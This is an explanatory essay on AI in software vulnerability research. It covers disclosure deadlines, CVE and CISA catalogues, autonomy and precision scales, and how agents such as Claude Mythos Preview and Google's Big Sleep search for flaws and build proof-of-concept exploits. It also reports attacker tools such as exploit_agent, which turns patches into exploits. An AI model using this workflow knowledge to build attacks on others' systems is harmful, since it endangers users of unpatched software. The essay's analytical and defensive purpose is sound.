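# AI and software vulnerabilities: does it replace skilled researchers or amplify them?

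## What happens between a software flaw and an attack?

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make the software do something it should not allow, such as hand over another user's files or run a stranger's code. Large programs always contain some, and many go unnoticed for years. Until recently, skilled specialists found, proved and repaired them with the help of automated tools. Since 2024, systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have been doing parts of this work. According to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two universities, the AI company Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human intervention. Researchers, software maintainers and AI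 companies disagree about how much of the specialist's job such systems replace. The job has many parts, and a gain in one does not necessarily carry over to the next.

### One flaw in sudo, 2011 to 2022

The buffer overflow is one of the oldest and simplest kinds of vulnerability. A program sets aside a stretch of memory, the buffer, to hold some input, perhaps a hundred characters of text. If the program doesn't check the input's length correctly, a longer input runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites the memory next to it. Usually the program just crashes. But the overwritten memory may hold something that determines what the program does next, such as the address of the next instruction, and an attacker who chooses the overflowing characters carefully can then take control.

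A mistake of this kind entered sudo in July 2011. Sudo is a small utility on almost every Unix-like computer that lets a user run commands with another user's rights, by default those of root, the administrator account with full control of the machine. *CVE-2021-3156* (2021), by the security company Qualys, explained that the flaw let any ordinary user of a machine become root. Qualys researchers found it nearly ten years after it was introduced. They told sudo's maintainers privately on 13 January 2021, according to Security Affairs' *Heap-based buffer overflow in Linux Sudo*, and went public on 26 January. The maintainers released a repaired version the same day. Edge (2021), writing for the Linux news site LWN, called the flaw "bog-standard" and thought that someone reading the code, or an automated test, might have caught it earlier.

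On 6 April 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, according to the entry *CVE-2021-3156* on a site that follows the list. By then, the fix had been available for more than fourteen months.

Most discovered vulnerabilities go through the same stages, which Lbath and colleagues list in order. A researcher picks a target, finds a flaw and proves that it is real, usually by triggering it. The researcher reports it to the maintainer, who triages it by deciding whether the report is right, how serious the flaw is and who should fix it. The maintainer then writes, tests and releases a patch, which everyone who runs the software has to install. An attack can come any time after an attacker learns of the flaw, which may be before any honest researcher finds it.

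### Finding is not exploiting

To turn a software flaw into an attack, someone needs an exploit, which is an input that triggers the flaw or a program that produces that input. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses a buffer overflow to distinguish discovery from exploit development. Discovery means spotting the lines of code that could corrupt memory. Exploit development means working out the exact input that corrupts memory so that the program crashes on demand or runs the attacker's commands.

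The proof-of-concept code that accompanies a vulnerability report is often far from a usable exploit. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, defends publishing such code partly on the grounds that in almost all cases an attacker would still have to do substantial research and development (Google Project Zero, 2019). Modern systems have several layers of defence, so a practical attack often needs a chain of exploits, and a typical Project Zero report covers only one part of that chain.

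The best-known figure for how long it took to turn a flaw into an exploit before AI comes from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) drew on rare access to a professional vulnerability-hunting group's private stock of more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016. The group took a median of 22 days to turn a discovery into a fully working exploit (Federal Times, 2017). Its members were experts, some of whom had worked for nation-states, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. A less practised team would presumably have taken longer, and nobody knows how typical this one anonymous group's collection was.

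That stock consisted of zero-days. Here, a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about; the name refers to the number of days the maker has known. Ablon and Bogart apply the word to any vulnerability without a public fix, and others use it only for flaws that attackers used before the maker knew of them. RAND's zero-days stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them, though a quarter became public within eighteen months.

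An n-day is a vulnerability that has been disclosed or patched but remains on machines whose owners have not updated them. The sudo flaw became an n-day on 26 January 2021. N-days suit attackers with fewer resources because someone else has already done the hard part of the search. Attackers compare the old code with the patched code and, as Google Project Zero has observed, quickly work out the details even when the maker withholds them. Releasing a fix therefore increases the risk to users who do not install it.

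### Who did the work, and why experts were scarce

Before AI, the people searching for software flaws included specialist researchers at companies such as Qualys and Google, and independent hunters seeking bug bounties, the rewards that software makers pay for valid reports. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) also lists businesses that sold subscriptions to zero-days. Intelligence agencies and militaries kept zero-days for their own operations, so governments had to weigh each flaw's value as a weapon against the safety of everyone running the software.

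Machines helped search for flaws long before language models did. The main technique was fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for failures. A fuzzer needs no understanding of the program. It may send a million malformed image files to an image viewer and save the few that make it crash. It runs day and night at little cost, but it finds only flaws that its inputs happen to reach and that cause a visible failure. A person must then sort through the crashes, some of which are harmless, some duplicates and a few dangerous. Lbath and colleagues note that fuzzers and other automated tools could produce large numbers of candidates, many of them false, so experts still had to do the triage, proof and repair.

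Two fuzzing systems from those years show that the backlog formed at the repair stage. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, tests open-source projects continuously and is built into their workflow. Of the 23,907 bugs it had reported by 2021, the projects fixed 71 percent within 90 days. Syzbot does similar work on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and sends its findings to the kernel's volunteer and corporate maintainers. They fixed 26 percent of its 8,387 reports from 2019 to 2023 within 90 days. Lbath and colleagues warn that the two systems differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Many of the bugs also had no bearing on security. Even so, tools were finding bugs faster than kernel maintainers repaired them years before any language model was used for this work.

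### Ninety days of silence

A researcher who finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell and when. Under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice today, the researcher tells the maintainer privately and allows a fixed period, commonly 90 days, for a fix before publishing.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let software makers decide when to release fixes. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The researchers later adopted a deadline. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the maker has 90 days to release a patch, and Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch comes out. For example, if the maker releases a patch on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77. If the maker misses the deadline, the details come out on day 90, unless it can promise a patch within another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker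 has seven days instead of 90.

Between February 2015 and July 2025, by Google's count, software makers fixed 96.9 percent of the flaws its Project Zero team reported "under deadline". That figure includes fixes made during the 14-day grace period; about 85 percent were fixed within 90 days. The deadline still applies. In early November 2026, the team's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, showed that fixes for that year's reports had taken from 0 to 101 days and that six reports had passed their deadline without a fix.

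Keeping a flaw secret for a long time makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. RAND's data supported that assumption: outsiders rediscovered about 5.7 percent of the group's zero-days a year. But that figure includes only flaws that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that it therefore doesn't measure what critics of secrecy most want to know, which is how often hostile agencies find the same flaw and also keep quiet. Project Zero already believed that attackers were finding many of the same flaws as its own researchers. In 2026 the security researcher Himanshu Anand went further and argued that the assumptions behind the 90 days no longer hold, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

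### What the public records count

Once a flaw is public, it normally receives a numbered record in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Sudo's was CVE-2021-3156. Several hundred organisations can assign numbers, among them software makers, open-source projects, researchers, bounty companies and national response teams. CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the maker of the affected product the first opportunity to assign one in many cases. Under the rules, a flaw should get a number whether or not a fix exists, and products with the same faulty code should share a single number. Flaws that their finders keep secret never appear. New records more than doubled in 2026, but because the catalogue counts only disclosed flaws, the increase could come from more searching, more willingness to publish, or more flaws.

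Many records carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under a standard called CVSS. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, lists scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and those from 9.0 as critical on the current scale. The score reflects factors such as whether an attack can be carried out over a network and how complicated it is. It does not predict whether anyone will attack, and the security company Rapid7 (2023) cautions against using the base score alone to judge risk. Scoring also takes expert time, and NIST (2026) acknowledged that it fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up, partly because submissions kept increasing. Since April 2026, it has added its own scores and product details only to records that meet its priority criteria.

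CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue comes closer to recording actual attacks. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires a listed flaw to have a CVE number, reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack, and a clear remedy. Failed attempts count, even against a decoy machine, but scanning for vulnerable computers and publishing a proof of concept do not. An entry's date is the day CISA listed the flaw, which can be long after the first attack. On 26 August 2026, CISA added two eleven-year-old vulnerabilities, along with a flaw in Citrix's NetScaler networking products that had been patched eight weeks earlier (ComplianceHub.Wiki, 2026).

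### Five clocks

The timeline from flaw to attack contains at least five periods that start and stop at different events, though people often speak of it as one.

| Clock | Starts | Stops | The sudo flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find | A programmer introduces the flaw | Someone discovers it | About nine and a half years |
| Time to exploit | Discovery | A working exploit exists | No public date |
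| Time to fix | The maintainer receives a report | A patch is released | 13 days |
| Time to deploy | Release of the patch | A given machine has it installed | Different for every machine |
| Time to first attack | Public disclosure | The first known attack | At most 435 days, going by CISA's listing |

Attacks can begin before a flaw is disclosed, and so before the repair period starts. One study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that zero-day attacks had been going on for 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw.

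Deployment is often the slowest stage to finish, and it takes the longest to observe. In large organisations, a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of machines. Phones and other devices can take longer still, because a chip maker may have a fix ready before the phone maker has built it into an update. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap" and argues that for the user a vulnerability is fixed only once the update is on the device. Project Zero's tracker records the first user device known to have received each fix, but for most of the fixed reports from 2026 it lists "Unknown". Governments can press for faster deployment by setting deadlines. In 2022 CISA gave federal agencies three weeks to deal with the sudo flaw; in August 2026 it gave them three days for one in Gitea, a program for hosting code. Under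 a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, agencies must put exposed and actively attacked systems first and may defer the rest.

According to the autonomy account, AI now finds and exploits vulnerabilities without skilled people, which greatly shortens the time between a flaw and an attack. According to the multiplier account, AI mainly helps skilled researchers do more. Their judgement is still the scarce input, so that time still depends on how quickly people make decisions and repair software.

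## What does each account claim, and what does it predict?

People on both sides accept that recent AI models find real vulnerabilities. Much of their disagreement is about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and at first gave only to selected partners.

### The autonomy account

A few days before that announcement, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek published the essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*. He predicted that a large share of high-impact vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, would soon consist of pointing an agent at a program's source code and typing "find me zero days". An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. In a short commentary with the same title, Willison (2026) attributed the agents' success to knowledge absorbed in training, skill at matching patterns, and brute force.

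Anthropic's own testers made the fullest case in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They reported that the model found almost all of its vulnerabilities "without any human intervention after an initial prompt", which was a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a security flaw in the program. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for a flaw that would let them run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete working exploit the next morning. The model also wrote exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks.

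If that is typical, computing power rather than expert time now limits the supply of exploits. Carlini and colleagues argue that protections that work mainly by making an attack tedious may become much weaker against a model that gets through tedious steps quickly. They say hard barriers, such as loading a system's code at an unpredictable place in memory, keep their value. The autonomy account does not imply that attackers win. Anthropic's testers expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous".

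John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, bases his argument on what attackers are doing. In May 2026 his group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. "The era of AI-driven vulnerability and exploitation is already here," he said, according to Fortune (2026). He added that there were probably many more such zero-days than Google could trace, as Axios reported in *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*.

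Hultquist, though, describes acceleration and says little about whether people are still involved. In a statement printed by SiliconANGLE (2026), he said that attackers use AI "to boost the speed, scale and sophistication of their attacks", which also fits the multiplier account. His group's report, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), calls AI tools "expert-level force multipliers". Google inferred that AI was used from the style of the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. Those signs suggest that a model wrote the code, but they don't show how closely a person directed it.

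Google's account of AI attacks moved closer to full autonomy in November. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a tool that Google's group found on an attacker's exposed server. The tool compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, drafts an exploit for the flaw the patch seems to repair, and runs the exploit automatically. Two months earlier, the group had said it had not seen fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets.

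One prominent supporter, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has withdrawn part of his claim. He told viewers in April that Mythos Preview was "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he wrote that finding serious flaws in every major system is not the same as stringing enough of them together to get in, and that iPhones in particular are very hard to break into. He still held that AI had become a very big problem for computer security, whether or not Mythos Preview was a large jump over its predecessors.

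### The multiplier account

Supporters of the multiplier account in its strongest form accept that models find vulnerabilities and sometimes exploit them unaided, but argue that a model's findings are only leads. Someone has to decide whether a lead is true, whether an attacker could reach the flaw in practice, and whether it matters to the people who run the software. Supporters therefore argue that people who already have that judgement get the most from the tool.

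The need for judgement depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. Anthropic reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of the 198 reports they reviewed. Schneier objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that this figure leaves out the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. A model that produces thousands of false alarms "still needs skilled and knowledgeable humans", he wrote, while one that is almost always right would be "a game changer". His objection matters more for some kinds of flaw than for others. For memory errors such as buffer overflows, Carlini and colleagues could use a tool that separates real flaws from imagined ones almost perfectly. They had no such tool for logic flaws, in which the program runs normally but gives access to the wrong person.

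In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026), Kara Sprague, chief executive of the bug bounty company HackerOne, argued that AI has automated "the floor" of the job and that people are moving to harder work. Her main reason is that thousands of independent researchers start from different places, while everyone who searches with the same few models misses the same flaws. Running one model a hundred times gives variations on one approach. Human researchers also notice flaws in business logic, where the code does what its author wrote but the rule itself can be abused.

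As evidence, Sprague reported that researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne's platform in the first half of 2026, over 25 percent more than a year earlier. The figure shows that companies still pay people for reports, but not how those people found the flaws, since a well-paid researcher may have left the search to an AI agent. Sprague's remark that easy findings now pay less is more informative, because one would expect that if automation had taken over the routine work.

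Albert Ziegler, head of AI at XBOW, which sells automated security testing, supplied the best-known phrase on this side. Ziegler (2026), in *Mythos for Offensive Security*, called a model "a brain without a body". The "body" is what a tester needs to probe a live website, and XBOW sells software that does this. In XBOW's tests, the model's performance fell more when it lost access to the running site than when it lost access to the source code, even though every flaw in the test set was visible in the code. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* instead presented the phrase as a point about people, saying that the models work best with a human whose skill matches their power.

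Ziegler concluded that Mythos Preview was "valuable, but not self-sufficient". He said it needed precise prompts, an explicit description of the threats to consider, and infrastructure to validate its findings. People write the prompts and threat descriptions, but software can validate the findings. So his evaluation only partly supports the multiplier account, and that support will weaken if better software takes over more of the work.

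Several companies also told Axios that the models did best alongside experienced researchers. Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Axios that this offers little comfort, because attackers already know how attacks work. If AI amplifies the skill people already have, attackers benefit too.

Two essays from think tanks in Washington apply the multiplier account to attackers. Jiwon Lim, in CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, argued that AI makes existing methods of attack faster and cheaper but does not produce zero-day exploits at scale. Lim wrote that few confirmed attacks had been autonomous, and that a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 was more representative. In that breach, a single capable operator used AI tools to improve exploits and automate reconnaissance across hundreds of servers, but still directed every stage. Lim accepted that Mythos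 Preview had found and exploited zero-days autonomously in tests, but argued that attackers in the field lagged well behind the laboratory. The discovery of exploit_agent has since narrowed that gap, though only for flaws that already have a patch.

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argued that Mythos lowers the cost of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. He wrote that the leading cyber powers have probably had similar abilities for years, but at greater expense and with thousands of hackers. Lewis's conclusion fits the multiplier account, in which AI makes each skilled worker more productive, better than his description of the change does. He describes it as substituting machines for labour, which would make workers less necessary.

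### Both sides have something to sell

Anthropic sells the models whose abilities its testers describe. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and promotes Google's own AI defence product. Ziegler's evaluation ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration of XBOW. HackerOne's business depends on companies continuing to pay human researchers. The think tanks don't sell security tools, but Lim's essay relies heavily on figures from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, which do sell them, and Lewis's essay contains no measurements.

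Some critics think these interests explain much of the alarm. Lewis attributed part of it to a public relations campaign for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the company that helped shape them. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a friend in cybersecurity who complained that it was unclear what role people played in Anthropic's findings.

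Statements that go against the seller's interest deserve more weight. Carlini and colleagues admitted that after several thousand scans, Mythos Preview had failed to exploit any of the Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely. They also said that staff had worked with the model to make some of its browser exploits more severe, and that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. On the other side, one of XBOW's testers said the model came closer to "just go and find something" than anything the tester had seen. Sprague wrote that the most advanced models find vulnerabilities and build chains of exploits "on their own", a large concession from someone whose company depends on human researchers.

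Anthropic also made some of its claims checkable by publishing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints computed from documents about flaws it could not yet disclose. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can compute its fingerprint and confirm that the text existed in April. Wiblin took this as a sign of confidence, since the company would lose credibility if the documents were weak. The hashes cannot show whether the flaws Anthropic chose to document are typical of the thousands it reported.

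### Fast finding, slow repair

Many people combine the two accounts, often holding that machines can find flaws autonomously while people still set the pace of repair. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, argued that AI is letting attackers and defenders automate discovery at scale. It also warned that hospitals, utilities and other stretched organisations already struggle to install available patches. It cited a survey of 150 organisations about the computer systems that run physical equipment such as power grids. Only 15 percent patched these systems monthly or more often. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about as many feared the downtime.

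Sprague takes a similar view of repair. According to HackerOne's data, companies cut the time to fix critical vulnerabilities by roughly 70 percent over the past year, but the backlog of unresolved ones grew because discovery sped up even more. She attributes the delay to confirming each flaw, judging what it threatens and deciding who should deal with it.

SANS, a security training organisation, argues instead that the "harness" matters more than the model. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, code to examine, instructions and checks. If SANS is right, the important skill is building a good harness. One expert team could build it, and many people without that skill could then use it.

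### Measuring what is left to the human

Both camps use the word "autonomous" loosely. Lbath and colleagues propose a scale from A0 to A5, modelled on the levels of driving automation, that defines each level by the work left to a person. They apply it separately to four tasks: finding a vulnerability, validating it, patching it and validating the patch. Validating a vulnerability means deciding whether a suspected flaw is real and, if it is, proving it.

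| Level | What the system does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | The whole task |
| A1 | Gives advice | Performs every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps | Specifies those steps |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task | Prepares each target, or steps in when the system gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task without intervention | Chooses the target |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets, works on many of them over long periods and recovers from its own failures | Nothing within the task |

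Under the scale, a person checking the results afterwards does not lower a system's level, so supporters of both accounts can describe the same system accurately and still disagree. For example, Anthropic paid security contractors to validate reports by hand before sending them to maintainers. Mythos Preview could still be at A4 for discovery, because the contractors came in after the model had finished. A supporter of the multiplier account would answer that the contractors' judgement was the scarce part.

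Lbath and colleagues therefore grade correctness as well. They measure precision, the share of delivered results that the maintainer, the vendor or an independent reviewer accepts as correct. At C0, most results fail, and the autonomy level doesn't count. At C1, most pass. At C2, they pass as often as an expert's would. Lbath and colleagues use a rate of about nine in ten when nobody has published an expert rate. C3 requires expert precision on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years, along with evidence that outsiders can check.

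Equally autonomous agents can create very different amounts of human work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent at A4 sends a maintainer 1,000 reports and that each takes two hours to check. At a precision of 55 percent (C1), checking them all takes 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, and 900 of those hours go to false alarms. At 95 percent, false alarms take up only 100 hours, and the maintainer might reasonably start checking only a sample.

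Precision also leaves out the flaws that a system misses, which nobody can count in real software. Lbath and colleagues found that agents had reached A4 on all four tasks by November 2026, but the scale does not cover deployment, so even that result does not mean that users have installed the patches.

### One flaw, four stages

A second invented example shows why the stages matter. Suppose that finding a flaw takes 60 days, proving it 10, fixing it 100 and deploying the fix 30. The defender has to complete all four stages, but an attacker needs only the first two if the proof is a working exploit. If AI cuts finding and proving to one day each and changes nothing else, the attacker's total falls from 70 days to 2, while the defender's falls from 200 to 132.

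| Stage | Without AI (days) | With AI (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 60 | 1 |
| Proving | 10 | 1 |
| Fixing | 100 | 100 |
| Deploying | 30 | 30 |
| Defender's total | 200 | 132 |
| Attacker's total | 70 | 2 |

The defender finishes about 1.5 times as fast, and the attacker 35 times as fast. A tool can thus find and prove flaws fully autonomously and still cut the defender's timeline by only about a third. Even if those two stages took no time, the defender would still need 130 days for fixing and deployment. If AI cut fixing from 100 days to 10 as well as speeding up finding and proving, the defender's total would drop to 42 days, 30 of them for deployment.

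If attacker and defender start together and work at the same speed, the 35-fold gain doesn't change how long each flaw is open to attack. Without AI, the attacker has an exploit on day 70 and the repaired software reaches the machine on day 200. With AI, those dates are day 2 and day 132, so the machine is exposed for 130 days in both cases. But an attacker working on one flaw at a time could finish about 180 exploits a year instead of about five. The people doing repairs would also receive far more reports, so their 100 days would probably grow.

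Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that n-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days because attackers can use the patch as a guide to the flaw. For example, if an attacker needs ten days to turn a patch into an exploit and a machine gets the update after 30 days, the machine is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days, and only faster deployment can reduce it.

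### Where the predictions differ

The simplest difference is in who finds vulnerabilities. If AI replaces skilled researchers, newcomers and unattended agents should find many serious ones. If it amplifies skill, people who were already good at the work should find most of the serious ones.

For the same reason, the multiplier account implies that gains rise with skill, but its supporters disagree about this. Lim expects groups in the middle to gain most, because they know enough to check a model's output and have lacked the resources to work quickly. Lewis expects the countries and criminals with the fewest resources to gain most, which fits the autonomy account better. Who gains most also depends on whether gains are measured in proportion or in absolute numbers. A novice who goes from no working exploits to two gains more in proportion than an expert who goes from ten to thirty, but the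 expert adds ten times as many.

If AI can find flaws cheaply on its own, attacks that use new zero-days, here meaning flaws attacked before the maker knew of them, should become more common. But Riley reports that Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to point models at n-days, since a patch gives them a limited amount of code to study. A low count of zero-day attacks would therefore support Lim's view of what attackers do, but it would not refute the claim that AI can work alone.

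| Question | Autonomy account | Multiplier account | Autonomous finding, human-paced repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds flaws? | Agents, and people with little training | Mostly established researchers, each finding more | Agents, and people with little training |
| Do gains rise with skill? | No; novices catch up | Yes, at least above a minimum of competence | Little for finding, strongly for triage and repair |
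| How many attacks use new zero-days? | More, unless n-days are easier | Few; attackers mostly speed up known methods | More, but n-days grow faster as patches wait |
| Which clocks move? | Finding, exploit and first attack shorten sharply | All shorten modestly, at the pace of human decisions | Finding and exploit shorten; fixing and deployment barely move |

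## How does an AI system search for a vulnerability and prove it is real?

A language model by itself takes a prompt and returns one answer. To search a program for flaws, it has to act, see what happened and try again. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cycle: an agent observes the current state, picks an action such as running a tool, carries it out, and reasons about the result before choosing the next. People write the scaffold around the model that makes this cycle possible, so some of their expertise is built in before the search begins.

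### From a list of files to a proof

Carlini and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview with a simple scaffold. They chose a project, which was open-source in most of the published cases, and put its source code and a working copy of the program in a container isolated from the internet and other machines. They then started Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, inside the container with Mythos Preview as the model.

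The model then decides where to look by rating each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles logins or parses raw data from the internet gets a 5, since outsiders can send input straight to that code. The testers run many agents in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files. Each agent gets a different file, because agents with the same starting point might find the same flaw hundreds of times.

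Each agent reads its code and forms a hypothesis, for example that a length check misses one case. It then runs the program to test the hypothesis. If the result is unclear, it can add logging or use a debugger, which pauses a running program so that the agent can inspect its memory. Then it revises the hypothesis or drops it. At the end, the agent either reports that it found no flaw or writes a bug report with a proof-of-concept exploit and the steps to reproduce the failure.

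Most of these runs find nothing useful. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that produced the most serious finding cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

A fresh Mythos Preview agent then reviews each report to confirm that it is "real and interesting". This agent filters out reports that are technically correct but describe minor problems in obscure situations. Professional human triagers check the most severe of the remaining reports before anyone contacts the maintainer.

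Closed-source software needs an extra step because the testers have only the compiled program. The model first reconstructs plausible source code from it. The agents then search that reconstruction and check any suspected vulnerabilities against the original program.

### One search in SQLite

Big Sleep, an agent built by Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind, works in a similar loop. The search that led to its first find in widely used software, in 2024, is one of the best documented of its kind. The team collected recent changes to SQLite, a popular database engine, and removed the trivial ones by hand. They gave the agent the details of a change and asked it to look for related flaws that the change had not fixed. Google Project Zero (2024) thought this suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search, because a past bug suggests that a similar one may be nearby.

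Big Sleep grew out of an earlier Google scaffold called Naptime. Glazunov and Brand (2024) gave Naptime's agent four tools: a code browser, a Python environment for calculations and for building inputs, a debugger, and a reporter. When the agent uses the reporter to report success, a separate controller program checks whether the target crashed.

In the successful SQLite run, the agent read the change and guessed that the database might mishandle certain search conditions. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test failed because it needed a component missing from this copy of SQLite. The agent searched the code for one that was present, rewrote the input and tried again. The program crashed, though in a different function from the one the agent had suspected.

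SQLite uses the column number −1 to mark a row's own identifier. The faulty function treated it as an ordinary column number, so the program could write to memory just before the start of a buffer. Google Project Zero noted that the agent had been "quite vague" about the flaw until the crash and much clearer afterwards. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

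*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) describes how Google's agent Big Sleep now does a daily review of new changes to V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and writes a test case for any bug it finds. ClusterFuzz, Google's system for handling crashes, sorts the results and files them in Chrome's issue tracker. For Big Sleep's 2025 reports, a Google spokesperson quoted in Dataconomy's *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (2025) said that a human expert reviewed each report before Google sent it, but that the agent had found and reproduced every flaw without human intervention.

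### Why a proof counts for more than an explanation

A language model can write a fluent, detailed report about a flaw that does not exist, and the maintainer who receives it has to read the code to find out. If the report includes an input that makes the program fail, the maintainer can run that input instead. Software can also run it automatically, without interpreting the code. Glazunov and Brand call this "perfect verification". They think the crashing inputs that fuzzers produce are a major reason why fuzzing became far more widely used than static analysis, which examines code without running it.

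Tests of Naptime on artificial buffer overflow puzzles show how much a scaffold can add. Without it, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had to answer immediately from the source code and scored 0.20 out of 1 with twenty attempts at each puzzle. With Naptime's tools, room to reason and automatic checking, it scored 1.00. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 0.19 to 0.21, apparently because weaker models could not use the tools reliably. So a good scaffold helps a great deal, as SANS argues, but only if the model is capable enough to use it. The tests cannot show how much of the gain came from checking and how much from the tools, because Naptime introduced them together.

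Memory errors are the easiest vulnerabilities to check. Developers can build a program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that checks the program's memory accesses and stops the program when an access goes out of bounds. An overflow that might have silently damaged nearby data then causes an immediate crash, with a label that identifies the error. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 reported 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real. Carlini and colleagues credit this kind of check for that accuracy.

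A logic error, such as a login function that lets in the wrong person, usually doesn't cause a crash or anything else that a general-purpose tool can recognise as forbidden. An agent can demonstrate that a stranger gets in, but showing that this is a bug requires knowing that the developers meant to keep strangers out. That is obvious for a login page, but in other programs the intended behaviour may be recorded only in the documentation, or known only to a developer.

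A Mythos Preview scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, produced five findings, according to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Curl's security team examined them for a few hours and confirmed one vulnerability, of low severity. Another finding was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that the documentation already explained.

Even a proof that runs may not trigger the flaw the tester had in mind. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 344 known vulnerabilities in browser engines and the Linux kernel. Earlier benchmarks accepted a proof if it crashed the old version of a program and not the patched one, but that rule wrongly rejects an agent that reaches the same flaw by a route the patch missed. Lee and colleagues ran each proof on the vulnerable, fixed and latest versions and had a language model judge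 the evidence. When the judge accepted a proof, it was right 99.1 percent of the time.

Proving that a flaw is real doesn't show that it matters. From April to September 2026, Big Sleep filed 441 reports about V8, of which 95 were classed as vulnerabilities in Chrome's tracker. Groß counted 45 of those 95 that led to a fix and were neither duplicates nor intended behaviour. Many of the reports not classed as vulnerabilities described real configuration problems with little effect on security.

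Building a full exploit can settle whether a bug matters, sometimes against an expert's first impression. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they might have dismissed one overflow in the FreeBSD operating system after only reading the code, because a standard protection normally blocks that kind of attack. Mythos Preview's working exploit showed that the protection was missing from that code.

### How many reports does a person read for each real flaw?

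The amount of review work depends on the tool's precision, which is the fraction of its reports that describe real flaws. If the precision is p, a person who reads every report reads an average of 1/p reports for each real flaw. At a precision of 5 percent, that is 20 reports, 19 of them false alarms. At 90 percent, it is about 1.1 reports, or one false alarm for every nine real flaws.

Real projects cover almost this whole range. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of reports confirmed ranged from about 5 percent at curl in 2025 to 97 percent at wolfSSL, an encryption library. Anthropic scanned open-source projects with Mythos Preview, and outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 90.6 percent were valid.

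| Reports | Precision | Reports read per real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Received by curl in 2025 | About 5% | 20 |
| A later AI scan of curl (45 reports) | 11.1% | 9 |
| Mythos Preview's scan of curl (5 findings) | 20% | 5 |
| Mythos Preview's assessed findings in open-source projects | 90.6% | 1.1 |
| Received by wolfSSL | 97% | 1.03 |

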